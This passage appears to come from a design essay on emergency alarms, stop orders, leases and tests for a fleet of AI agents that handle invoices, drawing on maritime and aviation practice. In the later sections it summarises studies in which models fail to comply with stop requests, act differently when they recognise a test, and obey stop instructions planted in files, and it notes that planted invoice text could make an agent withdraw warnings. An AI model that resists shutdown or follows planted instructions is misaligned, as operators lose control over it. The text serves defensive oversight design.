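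With these weights, the system can miss careless approval early in a shift. A rested operator who approves ten requests in a row, taking two seconds on each, scores zero on the first two measures. If he gets full marks on the other three, his score is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55, well above the limit. Three very fast approvals of high-risk actions should be enough for the company to bring in a second person, whatever the score.

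The rest period usefully blocks only approvals, so a tired operator can still terminate a session. But it doesn't reduce the number of requests, so whoever takes over will tire just as quickly. The approver in the example received a request about every two minutes, five times the acceptable rate in EEMUA 191. The company should treat each forced rest as evidence that its agents are asking for approval too often.

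### When nobody answers

Under the earlier assumptions about how often the three operators are reachable, one alarm in a thousand goes unanswered. With 101 alarms a day, this happens about once every ten days, and with two a day, about once every year and a half. The company has to decide in advance whether the agent pauses or continues when nobody answers.

If no one on the list responds in time, Sato's system suspends the work, or ends the session if the company has configured it to. It never approves the action at that point. It can approve an action automatically earlier, when one person's time runs out, but only if policy permits the action and the company hasn't classed it as high-value. OpenAI reports that it is still building a similar default, which would automatically terminate evaluations if paged staff don't respond within a short time.

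The cost of each default depends on how often the alarms are real. Suppose nobody answers an alarm about one agent from 02:00 until 08:00. The earlier figures imply that an idle agent costs $250 per hour, so an unnecessary pause costs $1,500. If the alarm is real, letting the agent continue costs $50,000.

| False-alarm rate of the monitor | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of pausing |
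|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $446 | $1,487 |
| 0.01% | $4,128 | $1,376 |
| 0.001% | $23,684 | $789 |

With the worst monitor, continuing is cheaper than pausing, which helps explain why people ignore such monitors. Pausing becomes cheaper once more than about 2.9% of alarms are real. But the $50,000 figure for harm may be too low for an agent that works unattended for six hours and could make 10,800 wrong writes. If the harm exceeded about $167,000, pausing would be cheaper even with the worst monitor, and a leak of customer records could easily cost that much.

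A narrower pause avoids most of this dilemma. If the harness blocks only payments to the suppliers whose details changed, the pause costs $150 over the six hours. It is then worthwhile if just 0.3% of alarms are real, so it is justified even with the worst monitor. This calculation assumes that the alarm has identified the right suppliers and that the fault is confined to one agent. The second assumption did not hold at OpenAI, where freezing a single agent would have left hundreds of others on the message board.

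Attackers can exploit either default. If agents pause when nobody answers, someone who can trigger alarms at night can keep them idle until morning. Sato therefore limits how often an agent can escalate on its own initiative. If agents continue, an attacker who wants money only has to keep the operators busy, which is easy to do with a flood of false alarms. A company that makes payments loses less from idle agents than from theft.

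The company might set these defaults.

| Alarm | While an operator is deciding | If nobody answers within six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes at an unusual rate | Throttle the agent | Pause the agent |
| Bank details change without a request | Block payments to those suppliers | Keep the block and pause the agent's other changes to bank details |
| Customer records leave the company | Pause the agent and block its outgoing traffic | Revoke its credentials |
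| Several agents raise the same alarm | Throttle every agent that uses the suspect component | Pause all of them |

Each of these restrictions stays in place until a person lifts it. The harness should run the six-minute countdown itself and start it when the alarm occurs, even if the paging service hasn't confirmed delivery. Otherwise, if the paging service failed, the countdown would never start and the agent would remain under only the milder restriction.

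## Rules that keep routine traffic off the channel

An emergency channel with spare capacity, valid signatures and a backup path can still fail if people and agents use it for ordinary business. An agent that reports every missing order number as an alarm delays real alarms and gives operators a reason to stop reading them. The channel therefore also needs rules on what anyone may send and in what form, who must listen, when others must keep quiet, where a conversation moves after first contact, and what happens after misuse. Ships have followed similar rules on shared emergency frequencies for more than a century.

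### How ships share channel 16

Channel 16 on marine VHF radio carries distress and safety messages, and ships also use it to call each other. Once two ships have made contact, they move their conversation to a working channel. The U.S. Coast Guard (2024) warns that false distress calls and needless chatter on channel 16 can interfere with real rescues and delay help. According to the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *Radios That You Need*, the FCC made channel 9 a second calling channel for pleasure boats at the Coast Guard's request. WKGC's *U.S. Coast Guard Urges Maritime Safety Through Proper Radio Use* (2024) reports that boaters should also use channel 9 to test their radios.

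The Radio Regulations of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, divide urgent messages into three grades. The last column shows what each grade might mean at the invented company.

| Grade | Spoken signal | Use at sea | Use at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Mayday | A vessel or person is in grave and imminent danger and needs help at once | Harm is happening now and will continue until someone acts |
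| Urgency | Pan-pan | A very urgent message about someone's safety | Harm is likely, or a restriction is holding it back for the moment |
| Safety | Sécurité | A warning about navigation or weather | Other agents should avoid a suspect file or service |

A mayday call also has a standard form. The caller gives the ship's name and position before describing the problem, so rescuers know where to go even if the radio then fails. The company's alarms arrive whole or not at all, so field order matters less, but the harness should still require the essential fields.

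A ship can also send its first alert digitally on channel 70, where voice calls are not allowed. The alert contains the ship's nine-digit identity, a code for the kind of emergency and, if the radio has it, the ship's position. A coast station acknowledges the alert, and the people involved then talk on channel 16. The company can copy this division by using a short coded alarm to get an operator's attention and keeping the logs, questions and explanations in a separate incident thread.

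### Listening and keeping silent

These rules only help if someone is listening to the channel. The U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *Radio Watchkeeping Regulations* describes a charter boat that missed a severe storm warning because its radio was on the wrong channel. The boat sank and people died. In another case, the crew of a yacht in trouble off Mexico sighted a passenger ship, but its radio was improperly switched off and they had to attract its attention some other way.

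An older US rule, reproduced in Chan Robles' *47 C.F.R. Subpart G*, required certain ships to assign the watch to a designated crew member, who could do other work as long as it didn't make the watch less effective. The company can adopt the same rule for its operator on duty. On the agents' side, the harness monitors the channel, and no agent should be able to turn this monitoring off.

During a rescue, the station in charge can impose radio silence. Everyone who isn't involved must then stay off the frequency until it lifts the order, though another vessel in distress may still call. On 2182 kHz, an older voice frequency, silence is scheduled. Under US rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, coast stations must not transmit there for three minutes starting on each hour and half hour, except for distress, urgency or safety messages. This keeps routine traffic off the frequency for a tenth of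 the time so that listeners can pick out a weak call.

The company's broker doesn't need timed silences, since messages in separate queues can't drown each other out, but its operators need quiet during an incident. The operator in charge should be able to hold back urgency and safety alarms from agents that aren't involved. Distress alarms should still ring, and the system should log the alarms that are held back. Unlike a stop, this silence should end automatically after, say, 15 minutes unless the operator renews it, because a forgotten silence would hide new dangers.

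### What reduced false alerts

Rescue satellites used to monitor 121.5 MHz for signals from simple emergency beacons. The signals didn't identify the beacon, and well over 90% of the alerts were false. The satellites stopped processing that frequency in 2009. According to the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, they now receive only 406 MHz, and technicians usually test the newer beacons in a shielded room to avoid setting off false alerts. The FCC has also banned the manufacture, import and sale of the old aircraft beacons, though owners may keep using those they have.

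Most activations of 406 MHz beacons are still accidental. But each beacon transmits its own code, so if it is registered, a rescue centre can phone the owner before sending a helicopter. Identification has therefore done more to reduce wasted searches than to reduce accidental activations.

Two other measures restrict the sender. On a digital marine radio, the distress button sits behind a cover, and the user has to hold it down for a few seconds. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, also bars ships that receive an alert on channel 70 from relaying it digitally, because relays multiply a single mistake. The company needs the same rule for its agents, which may add evidence to another agent's alarm but may not raise a copy.

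### Chatter on the aviation emergency frequency

Aviation also has a shared emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz, which pilots call "guard". Some pilots misuse it even though they know what it is for. Air Facts' *Guard frequency in the age of social media* (2025) complains that pilots are supposed to monitor guard on every flight but mostly hear bad jokes, mockery and animal noises.

Heavy penalties have not stopped misuse of 121.5 MHz. NBAA (2017), a business aviation association, reported that the FCC promised aggressive enforcement in August 2017 after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said misuse was impeding its monitoring. Flying's *FCC Warns Pilots Not to Mess Around on 121.5 MHz* lists fines of up to $19,246 for a first offence and up to $144,000 for continuing offences, along with possible loss of equipment and criminal charges.

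On 12 April 2026, pilots near Reagan National Airport in Washington meowed over the radio, and when someone told them to be professional, they answered with more meows and barks (McMichael, 2026, *'Meow, meow'*). NBC News placed the exchange on 121.5 MHz, according to The Straits Times' *US pilots under probe for meowing and barking over air traffic control*. The FAA said it would investigate after verifying the recording. WSOC-TV's *FAA investigates pilots meowing, barking over flight radios* (2026) reports that a former controller defended the pilots to a local station, saying a little levity can reduce tension.

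Pilots who joke or meow on guard have another frequency for talking to each other, and they probably choose guard because so many people have to listen to it. They also run little risk, because a voice transmission doesn't identify its sender. If one such call in 10,000 led to the maximum first fine (an invented rate), the average fine per call would be $1.92. A radio that identified the sender would deter more of these calls than a tenfold increase in the fine.

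The greater harm is that people stop listening. In *Meow*, a thread on a pilots' forum, an anonymous airline pilot writes that chatter on guard, the aviation emergency frequency, has more than once drowned out controllers' instructions on other frequencies, so he often turns guard off. One post can't show how common this is, but the pilot is responding as an operator does when he mutes his pager.

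### What changes when the senders are agents

Unlike a radio regulator, the company can make most misuse impossible. Its agents raise alarms through their harness rather than writing to the emergency channel directly. The harness accepts only codes on a fixed list and adds the agent's identity itself. The list has no codes for routine problems, such as a missing order number, or for joke messages.

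The list of permitted uses has to be short and specific. The US Department of the Interior (2018) allows only three uses of its emergency frequency for aircraft: emergency contact between aircraft, emergency contact from the ground, and the initial call, recall or redirection of an aircraft when no other contact frequency is available. The condition on the third use would be hard to enforce by radio, but a harness can check directly whether the routine path is down.

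A fixed list will eventually lack a code for a real emergency. Marine radios have a code for "undesignated" distress, and the company needs a similar one for "other danger". Agents can use that code for anything they consider urgent, so the company still depends on their judgement for those messages.

Models can distinguish messages by severity. When Munirathinam showed agents the milder login notices, "throttle" and "warn", none withdrew in the 176 trials in which they saw the notice, although two of the same models always withdrew on "deny". But an agent raising an alarm has to choose the severity itself, which is harder than reading one that someone else has chosen.

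Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, as with a vote on a stop. Suppose that one invoice in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an agent flags 90% of dangerous invoices and 1% of harmless ones. When one agent raises an alarm, there is about an 8% chance that the danger is real. If a second agent whose errors are independent reads the same invoice and agrees, the chance rises to 89%. If the second agent is a copy that always reaches the same judgement, the chance stays at 8%, even if the other 198 agents also agree.

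The alarm system should therefore count separate pieces of evidence instead of agents. Two hundred alarms about one supplier list amount to one observation of that list. Throttling every agent when several raise the same alarm is still sensible, because a needless throttle does little harm. But an operator should check a source outside the agents, such as the payment service's log, before treating the number of alarms as proof.

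A different model could give a second opinion, but there are few to choose from. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The same weakness can also mean that no alert is sent, because all 200 copies may miss a danger that one overlooks.

### Voluntary rules for other firms' agents

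The company can't impose its harness on a supplier's agent that logs in to the company's invoice portal. It can publish machine-readable rules, but the evidence that such agents will follow them is weak. Only 6 of the 30 agents in the index have an explicit statement that their crawlers respect a website's robots.txt file. For 16, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access.

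The researchers read public documents and corresponded with developers but did not test how the agents behaved, so these figures are not compliance rates. An agent might obey robots.txt without a statement or ignore it despite having one. Perplexity also disputes that the rule applies to an agent that fetches a page for a user. It argues that such an agent is working like a human assistant and so need not follow a file written for crawlers.

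In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a file with more precise rules. A site can use it to forbid an agent from clicking certain buttons, limit it to ten posts an hour, or require a person's confirmation before it follows a link. The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on unsolicited messages to users.

The proposal is "non-enforceable by design", and a malicious agent can ignore the file. But software that controls a cooperative agent's browser can check rules about buttons before each click and block forbidden clicks without consulting the model. A guideline in ordinary language depends on the model to interpret and obey it, and a hostile site could use one to plant instructions. The company should therefore write rules that a program can check, such as "no more than one alarm a minute for each supplier" rather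 than "raise alarms responsibly".

A rule is also easier to apply when the company can identify the sender. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, including identifiers for individual agents and channels that separate agents' traffic from other traffic. It compares these systems to traffic lights and emergency lanes rather than driver training. A service could attract agents to a separate channel by allowing them more requests there, and could close that channel during an incident without locking people out.

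Such systems depend on other firms adopting them, and few have. In the index, only 7 of the 30 agents have published, stable identifiers and network addresses that let websites recognise them, while 6 are designed to look like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. Chan and colleagues also warn that a broadcast function, which would let one agent alert many others to a danger, could become a source of spam. The company should therefore accept an outside agent's alarm only if the agent belongs to a supplier the company has registered, and should send the alarm to an operator, never directly to its own agents.

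### The company's rules

The company's rule set might fit on half a page.

| Rule | How the company enforces it |
|---|---|
| The channel carries only listed orders and alarm codes | The harness refuses anything else and puts it in the routine queue |
| Every alarm has a grade, a code and the record affected | The harness adds the sender and time, and rejects an alarm with a compulsory field missing |
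| One named operator is on watch at all times | He stays on watch until the next operator accepts the shift on the console |
| During an incident, agents that aren't involved may raise only distress alarms | The alarm system holds back the rest, and the silence ends after 15 minutes unless the operator renews it |
| Discussion takes place in the incident thread | The channel accepts at most 500 characters of free text per alarm |
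| Someone reviews every false or refused alarm | The alarm system opens a review automatically |

The harness would allow this message: "Distress. Code D1, customer records leaving the company. Agent 112. Export 3307 to an unknown address, still running." It would refuse this one: "Distress. Invoice 8841 has no order number and the supplier is getting impatient. Please approve today." The refused message has no listed code, and waiting would do no harm. The harness notifies the agent that the message has gone to the routine queue, so the agent doesn't keep resending it.

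The agent could resend the same text under "other danger". The harness should let it through as an urgency alarm, because a program that judged whether an unfamiliar danger was plausible would sometimes reject a real one. The harness should refuse messages only for their form and let an operator judge the content. If many of these alarms turn out to be about invoices, the routine queue is probably too slow, and the company should fix both the queue and the agents' instructions.

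### Penalties and honest mistakes

Any penalty for misuse may also discourage genuine alarms. Suppose a clerk thinks the probability of real danger is *q*. He gains *b* if he raises an alarm and is right, and loses *P* if he is wrong. The comparison of costs used earlier for stop orders applies here too. If he considers only his own interests, he raises the alarm when

*q* > *P*/(*P* + *b*).

If thanks are worth $100 to him and a reprimand costs him $400, he stays silent unless he is more than 80% sure. For the company, a false alarm might cost $50 of an operator's time and a missed one $50,000, so it would want to hear from him at about 0.1%. (All these figures are illustrative, and a false alarm costs more when operators are already overloaded.)

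The size of this effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the calls that people decided not to make. Marine authorities take it seriously enough to treat mistakes differently from abuse. In the United States, knowingly sending a false distress message to the Coast Guard is a felony, and the sender is liable for the cost of the search. But under the FCC's marine rules, a false alert is punishable only if the sender transmitted it intentionally, failed to cancel it properly, made it impossible to verify, repeated it or used a false identity. Under the IMO's 1995 guidelines, authorities will normally take no action against a mariner who reports and cancels a false alert, although governments may prosecute repeated violations.

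Aviation also distinguishes accidental misuse from deliberate misuse. AOPA notes that pilots transmit on the wrong frequency by accident every day, for example by broadcasting a cabin announcement over the radio. Fines do little to prevent such mistakes. Pilots can report unintentional violations in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives the penalty if they report promptly.

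The company can apply the same principle. A clerk or operator who raises a false alarm in good faith explains what he saw, and reviewers look for a confusing screen or a badly defined code. A developer who labels routine approvals as distress to get faster answers is deliberately misusing the channel and should lose the right to change alarm settings.

Fines don't affect agents, but the company could discourage real alarms in the same way by telling its agents to avoid false ones above all else, or by choosing the model that raises the fewest false alarms. The instructions should give examples of both false alarms and missed emergencies. If an agent repeatedly misuses the distress grade, the harness can lower its unconfirmed alarms to urgency until someone has corrected the cause. The harness should not block the agent's alarms entirely, because the next one may be real.

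An agent may report that its alarm was a mistake, but only an operator should be able to close it. Otherwise, an attacker who had planted instructions in an invoice could make the agent withdraw a genuine warning. Reviews should also cover incidents in which no agent raised an alarm, and check whether any agent had seen the danger. A company that reviews only false alarms will find reasons to have its agents raise fewer alarms, and won't learn which real dangers they saw but didn't report.

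## Testing the channel and detecting its failure

The hypothetical company expects to order about four emergency stops a year. Between stops, an expired certificate, a changed firewall rule or an operator's new phone can break the channel without anyone noticing until an order fails to get through. The company has to find such faults itself, when a failed stop does little harm.

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the standard for emergency stops on machines, sets a useful target for these tests. It requires that a single human action start the stop, and that the stop be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. The standard doesn't apply to software, but the company can hold its stop button to the same requirements. A button that an operator can press only after signing in, finding the agent's page and confirming twice would fail the single-action requirement.

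### Checks, live stops and drills

The company needs three kinds of test because each covers something the others leave out. All the figures for the company below are illustrative.

The first is a continuous check of the path. Every minute, a program sends each harness a signed test order through the same queue and signature check as a real stop. The harness replies but changes nothing. The 200 orders take about 3% of the broker's capacity. If a harness fails to reply to three in a row, the alarm system pages an operator by a route that doesn't use the broker.

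A reply proves only that the order reached the harness. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes an experiment with eight gateways that guarded agents' tools. The researchers broke the link between four of the gateways and the receiver that passed revocations on to them. The receiver still recorded the revocation, but those four gateways stayed open and let through all 112 test calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. About half the calls got through because half the gateways were cut off, so the figure doesn't indicate how often such failures happen. The company should therefore also keep one dummy agent permanently blocked and have a program attempt a one-cent payment in its name through every gateway. A payment that succeeds shows that the block has failed at that gateway.

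Once a week, the company stops ten live agents. If each idle agent costs $250 an hour, stopping all ten for six minutes costs $250. The organiser picks the agents at random but makes sure that some are running a long script, using a helper on another machine or waiting for an approval. The organiser also writes down the pass condition beforehand. Khan did this for each framework test and measured at the point where the tool can no longer undo an action, such as the request that captures a payment. Timeouts need the same test, because in one framework the caller waited past the deadline and the action still took effect.

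Once a quarter, the team takes part in a full drill, which begins with an alarm and ends when the agents are working correctly again. At least one drill a year takes place at 02:00. The organiser also removes something the team normally relies on, such as the sign-in service or the main console, so that they have to use the printed gateway address or the key to the machine room.

### What to record and when to test again

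The results of one drill might look like this.

| Measure | How the company measures it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | From the order to the last harness's receipt | 1.8 seconds |
| Time to last action | From the order to the last write that any service accepted | 9.4 seconds for 199 agents |
| Agents missed | Agents with a write after the 10-second limit | 1, on an old version of the harness |
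| Time to safe resumption | From the order until every agent is working correctly | 3 hours 50 minutes |

The last figure is mostly time people spent checking interrupted payments by hand. The company should also record how long the operator took to decide and compare it with the 30 seconds in its time budget.

The slowest agent's delay matters more than the average delay. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a component that approves agents' actions checked for revocations every 5 seconds. It took an average of 2.6 seconds, and a maximum of 5.2, to begin refusing every request, so a company that planned around the average would allow only half the time needed in the slowest case.

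An old result says little about a system that has changed since. The company repeats the relevant tests after any of these changes:

- a new model or model version
- an update to the harness, its framework or a tool
- a new kind of work, or a new outside service that agents can write to
- a change to the network, the gateway, the sign-in service, the keys or the certificates
- growth of a quarter or more in the number of agents
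- a new operator, shift pattern or paging service

### Leases and heartbeats

Between tests, a harness may lose contact with the operators, and then no stop order can reach it. A heartbeat is a short message that the harness sends at regular intervals so that a monitor can tell when it has gone silent. With a lease, the company gives the harness permission to act for a limited time and keeps renewing that permission. If the renewals stop, the harness stops the agent.

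A heartbeat only provides information. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for reporting agents' states, has a server decide whether an agent is unreachable, because a crashed or compromised agent can't be trusted to report its own failure. The server can also detect an agent that is alive but making no progress. A harness can fail in a similar way if one thread keeps sending heartbeats after the thread that listens for stop commands has frozen. The listening thread should therefore send the heartbeats.

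A lease stops the agent when it expires, so its length needs more care. Suppose it lasts 30 seconds and the company renews it every 10. An agent stops only if three renewals in a row go missing. If 1% go missing, independently of each other, the chance of losing any particular three is 0.01³, or one in a million. The 200 agents together should receive 1,728,000 renewals a day, so the company can expect about 1.7 false stops a day. At $500 each, these stops would cost about $310,000 a year.

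With a 50-second lease, a false stop requires five missed renewals in a row and happens about once in 16 years. But after a real loss of contact, an agent can keep working for up to 50 seconds instead of 30 and make 25 writes instead of 15.

The company can get most of both benefits if the harness throttles the agent to a tenth of its normal rate after 30 seconds and stops it after 50. The agent then makes at most 16 writes. Across the company, the harness still throttles an agent by mistake 1.7 times a day, but the next renewal restores the agent's speed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a related arrangement in which an agent whose lease expires falls back to a small baseline of authority.

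Several details can defeat a lease:

- The lease may outlast the work. In a simulation in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), leases lasted 3,000 time steps and the run only 300, so no lease ever expired.
- A renewal may arrive late. If the harness counts 50 seconds from its arrival and the message spent 20 seconds in a queue, the agent can work for 70 seconds after the company last approved it. The harness should count from the time of issue.
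- Renewals may get through when a stop doesn't. If each renewal carries the number of the latest order for that agent, a harness that has not received that order knows it has missed something and can stop the agent.
- The agent may try to continue under its old lease when contact returns. In *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, the root agent rejects an expired lease, and the returning agent has to update its information and request a new authorisation.

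An expired lease also produces no receipt, since the harness is out of contact. The harness should record the expiry on disk and report it later, or the operators won't know when the agent stopped.

### When every lease expires at once

The figure of 1.7 false stops a day is correct only if the losses are independent. Suppose instead that the same 1% of renewals are lost because the server that issues them is down for one minute about 14 times a day. Each outage stops all 200 agents. If the operators restarted the agents each time, the company would have about 2,900 false stops a day, and the 50-second lease would not prevent any of them.

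With a 30-second lease, agents keep running through any outage shorter than 20 seconds, and an outage of 30 seconds or more stops them all. With a 50-second lease, the limits are 40 and 50 seconds. Adding a second lease server helps more than lengthening the lease, provided the two servers share no dependencies. The company should restart the lease server during a drill to see what happens.

Stopping may also be the wrong response to silence. Suppose an agent examines suspicious payments and places holds on them, and the payment service releases everything without a hold at 17:00. If the agent stops at 16:55, any suspicious payments it hasn't yet held go out. The company can make the agent safe to stop by reversing the default, so that the payment service releases only payments the agent has approved.

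*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a more troublesome case, in which a program starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from an agent. Stopping the agent then triggers new work, so a test should check for anything that starts after the stop as well as anything that continues.

Machine designers face the same question. ISO 13850 excludes machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and ISO also requires that a stop not interfere with other protection, such as the release of trapped people. The company should write down what happens to each kind of agent when the channel goes silent. For example, an agent that is reversing a batch of wrong payments might be allowed to finish the batch but lose its permission to start another.

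### What a run of successes proves

Suppose that all *n* test stops succeed. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Munirathinam's interceptor made 120 clean stops, but even if these had been a random sample of real emergencies, its failure rate could still be as high as 2.5%. At that rate, an order to stop all 200 agents would leave five running on average.

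To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 successful tests, which would take nearly six years at ten a week. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%. Testing a copy of the system once a minute would take only 50 hours, but the result would apply to live agents only to the extent that the copy resembles them.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. In a full drill, 200 agents run the same harness code, so the drill counts as only one trial for any bug they all share. After four clean drills, the upper bound on the chance that the whole system fails is 53%, calculated exactly because 3/*n* is too crude for so few trials. The company will learn more about shared failures by deliberately disconnecting components than by counting successful stops.

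### Why cooperative agents are not enough

Even a long clean record can mislead. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded sessions of agents at work, in six wordings and at ten points in each session, and recorded how seven models responded. Each model could call a tool to check the request's signature.

In sessions recorded from real software developers, Gemini 3.1 Pro never failed to comply in 3,000 tests. The formula would put its failure rate below 0.1%. Yet the same model failed to comply 1.1% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The bound did not apply to other tasks, and it was too optimistic even for developer sessions, because the 3,000 tests came from only 50 sessions.

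Wording and timing also affected compliance. In the developer sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with the plainest request, "Stop now, please", 18.2% of the time, compared with 6.1% across all six wordings. On Terminal-Bench, it resisted most at the start of a session (21.6%) and least at the end (2.9%). DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, resisted more towards the end on a software-repair benchmark. Some models treated a warning that they had nearly used up their budget as a reason to hurry.

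Signatures increased compliance but did not guarantee it. Without the checking tool, Claude Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23%. In the developer sessions, however, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine.

The models that obeyed stop requests most readily were also easier to fool. When Biyani and colleagues planted a stop request that the model could not verify in a file or database result, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Qwen in none. A company choosing a model should measure both how often it refuses genuine stop requests and how often it obeys planted ones. If the company measures only refusals, it might choose a model that a supplier could halt with a sentence in an invoice.

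A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Two other models judged how much the transcripts looked like an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored above 0.9 even before the stop request appeared, while the developer sessions scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with it. These scores don't measure whether the tested models recognised a test, but they suggest that recordings of real work make less obvious tests.

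Biyani and colleagues also blocked the commands that the models proposed, so a reply of "terminate" does not show that any process would have ended. They did not test whether an agent would try to keep its operator from making the request, so an agent that talked its operator out of stopping it would have counted as fully compliant.

The company should therefore test whether the stop works without the model's cooperation. In a copy of the system, it can replace the model with a small program that keeps requesting payments after a stop, starts a new helper and tries a second route to the payment service. If the stop holds, it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But the program will try only the tricks its author thought of, so security testers should also try to defeat the stop, perhaps with the help of a capable model.

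### The drill that became a missile alert

Drills can cause emergencies. On 13 January 2018, a drill at Hawaii's emergency agency went wrong and sent people in the state a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary findings of the FCC's investigation.

The night shift had already run one missile drill without trouble. Its supervisor decided to run another, without warning the officers, during the shift change because that was a difficult time to respond. The incoming supervisor thought the drill was for the night shift only, so he was not there to supervise it. At 8:05 the night supervisor played a recording over the phone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between used the script of a real alert, including the words "this is not a drill".

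One officer said in a written statement that he had heard those words but not "exercise", and that he had believed the threat was real. He refused to speak to the investigators, so they couldn't fully assess his account. At 8:07 he chose the live template from a menu that also held the test templates. The software displayed the same confirmation prompt it used for tests, and he clicked "yes".

The agency's director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false. At 8:12 the agency cancelled further transmission, but this did not recall the alerts already on people's phones or send an all-clear. Staff first met to discuss a correction at 8:27. They then called the federal emergency agency to confirm which kind of message to use, and wrote the text. The correction went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

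The FCC blamed the false Hawaii missile alert on human error and inadequate safeguards in its final report, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators that requiring a second person's approval would have prevented the alert, since only one officer thought the threat was real. She said the FCC planned to recommend, among other measures, separate live and test environments and a written procedure for correcting a false alert over the same systems that had carried it. In the final report, the FCC also advised against using the phrase "this is not a drill" in drills, according to Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018).

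Ontario had a similar accident two years later. According to the Government of Ontario, a duty officer meant to send a practice message at the start of a shift on 12 January 2020, but sent a live alert about an incident at a nuclear power station. The live and training systems could be open at the same time and used identical templates. He recognised the mistake immediately, but the correction took 108 minutes. A procedure for ending a false alert existed, but nobody consulted it that morning, no template was ready, and most supervisors had neither access to the system nor training on it.

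In both cases, staff knew within minutes that the alert was false, and the delay came from deciding what to send and how. If a drill at the company stopped all 200 agents by mistake, a delay of 38 minutes would cost about $32,000 in idle time, and one of 108 minutes would cost $90,000. The company should therefore keep a correction ready, such as "The stop at 14:02 was a mistake. Do not pay invoices by hand. We will release the agents in stages." It should send the correction to everyone who received the false message. It can also prepare the resume orders in advance, but without signing them, because a signed order expires after two minutes.

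The company's stops should still need only one person. The reverse of Hawaii's mistake is more dangerous for the company, because an operator who sends a test during a real emergency believes he has stopped the agents. Only a program should be able to send the test order that changes nothing, and that order should not appear on the operators' screens. The supervisor on watch should always know about a drill in advance, even if the operators don't, and everyone should know a phrase that means a real emergency has interrupted the drill.

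### An acceptance checklist

The company should let its agents handle real invoices only after every item below has passed. The times and counts are examples, and another company would need its own.

| Item | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Single action | An operator already on watch stops any agent, or all 200, with one action on the console |
| Continuous check | When a tester cuts the path to one harness, the alarm system pages an operator within 4 minutes |
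| Uncooperative agent | A program that ignores the stop and keeps requesting writes gets none accepted after 10 seconds, in 300 consecutive trials (a bound of 1%) |
| Scripts and helpers | After a stop in the middle of a script, no process of the agent or its helpers is running after 10 seconds, and nothing new starts in the next hour |
| Heavy traffic | With 30,000 invoices waiting in the broker, a stop still reaches the harness within 1 second |
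| Lost tools | With the broker, name servers and sign-in service disconnected one at a time, an operator stops an agent by another path within 2 minutes |
| Silence | After contact is lost, the harness throttles the agent within 30 seconds and stops it within 50, and the agent stays stopped when contact returns |
| False orders | The harness rejects a replayed resume, an expired one and one signed with a key that can only stop agents |
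| Night alarm | At 02:00, an operator accepts the alarm and chooses an action within 6 minutes, or the default restriction takes effect on time |
| Safe resumption | After a full drill, the ledger and the payment service agree on every interrupted invoice, with no payment lost or made twice |
| Correction | After a mistaken stop in a drill, everyone who received the first message has the correction within 5 minutes |
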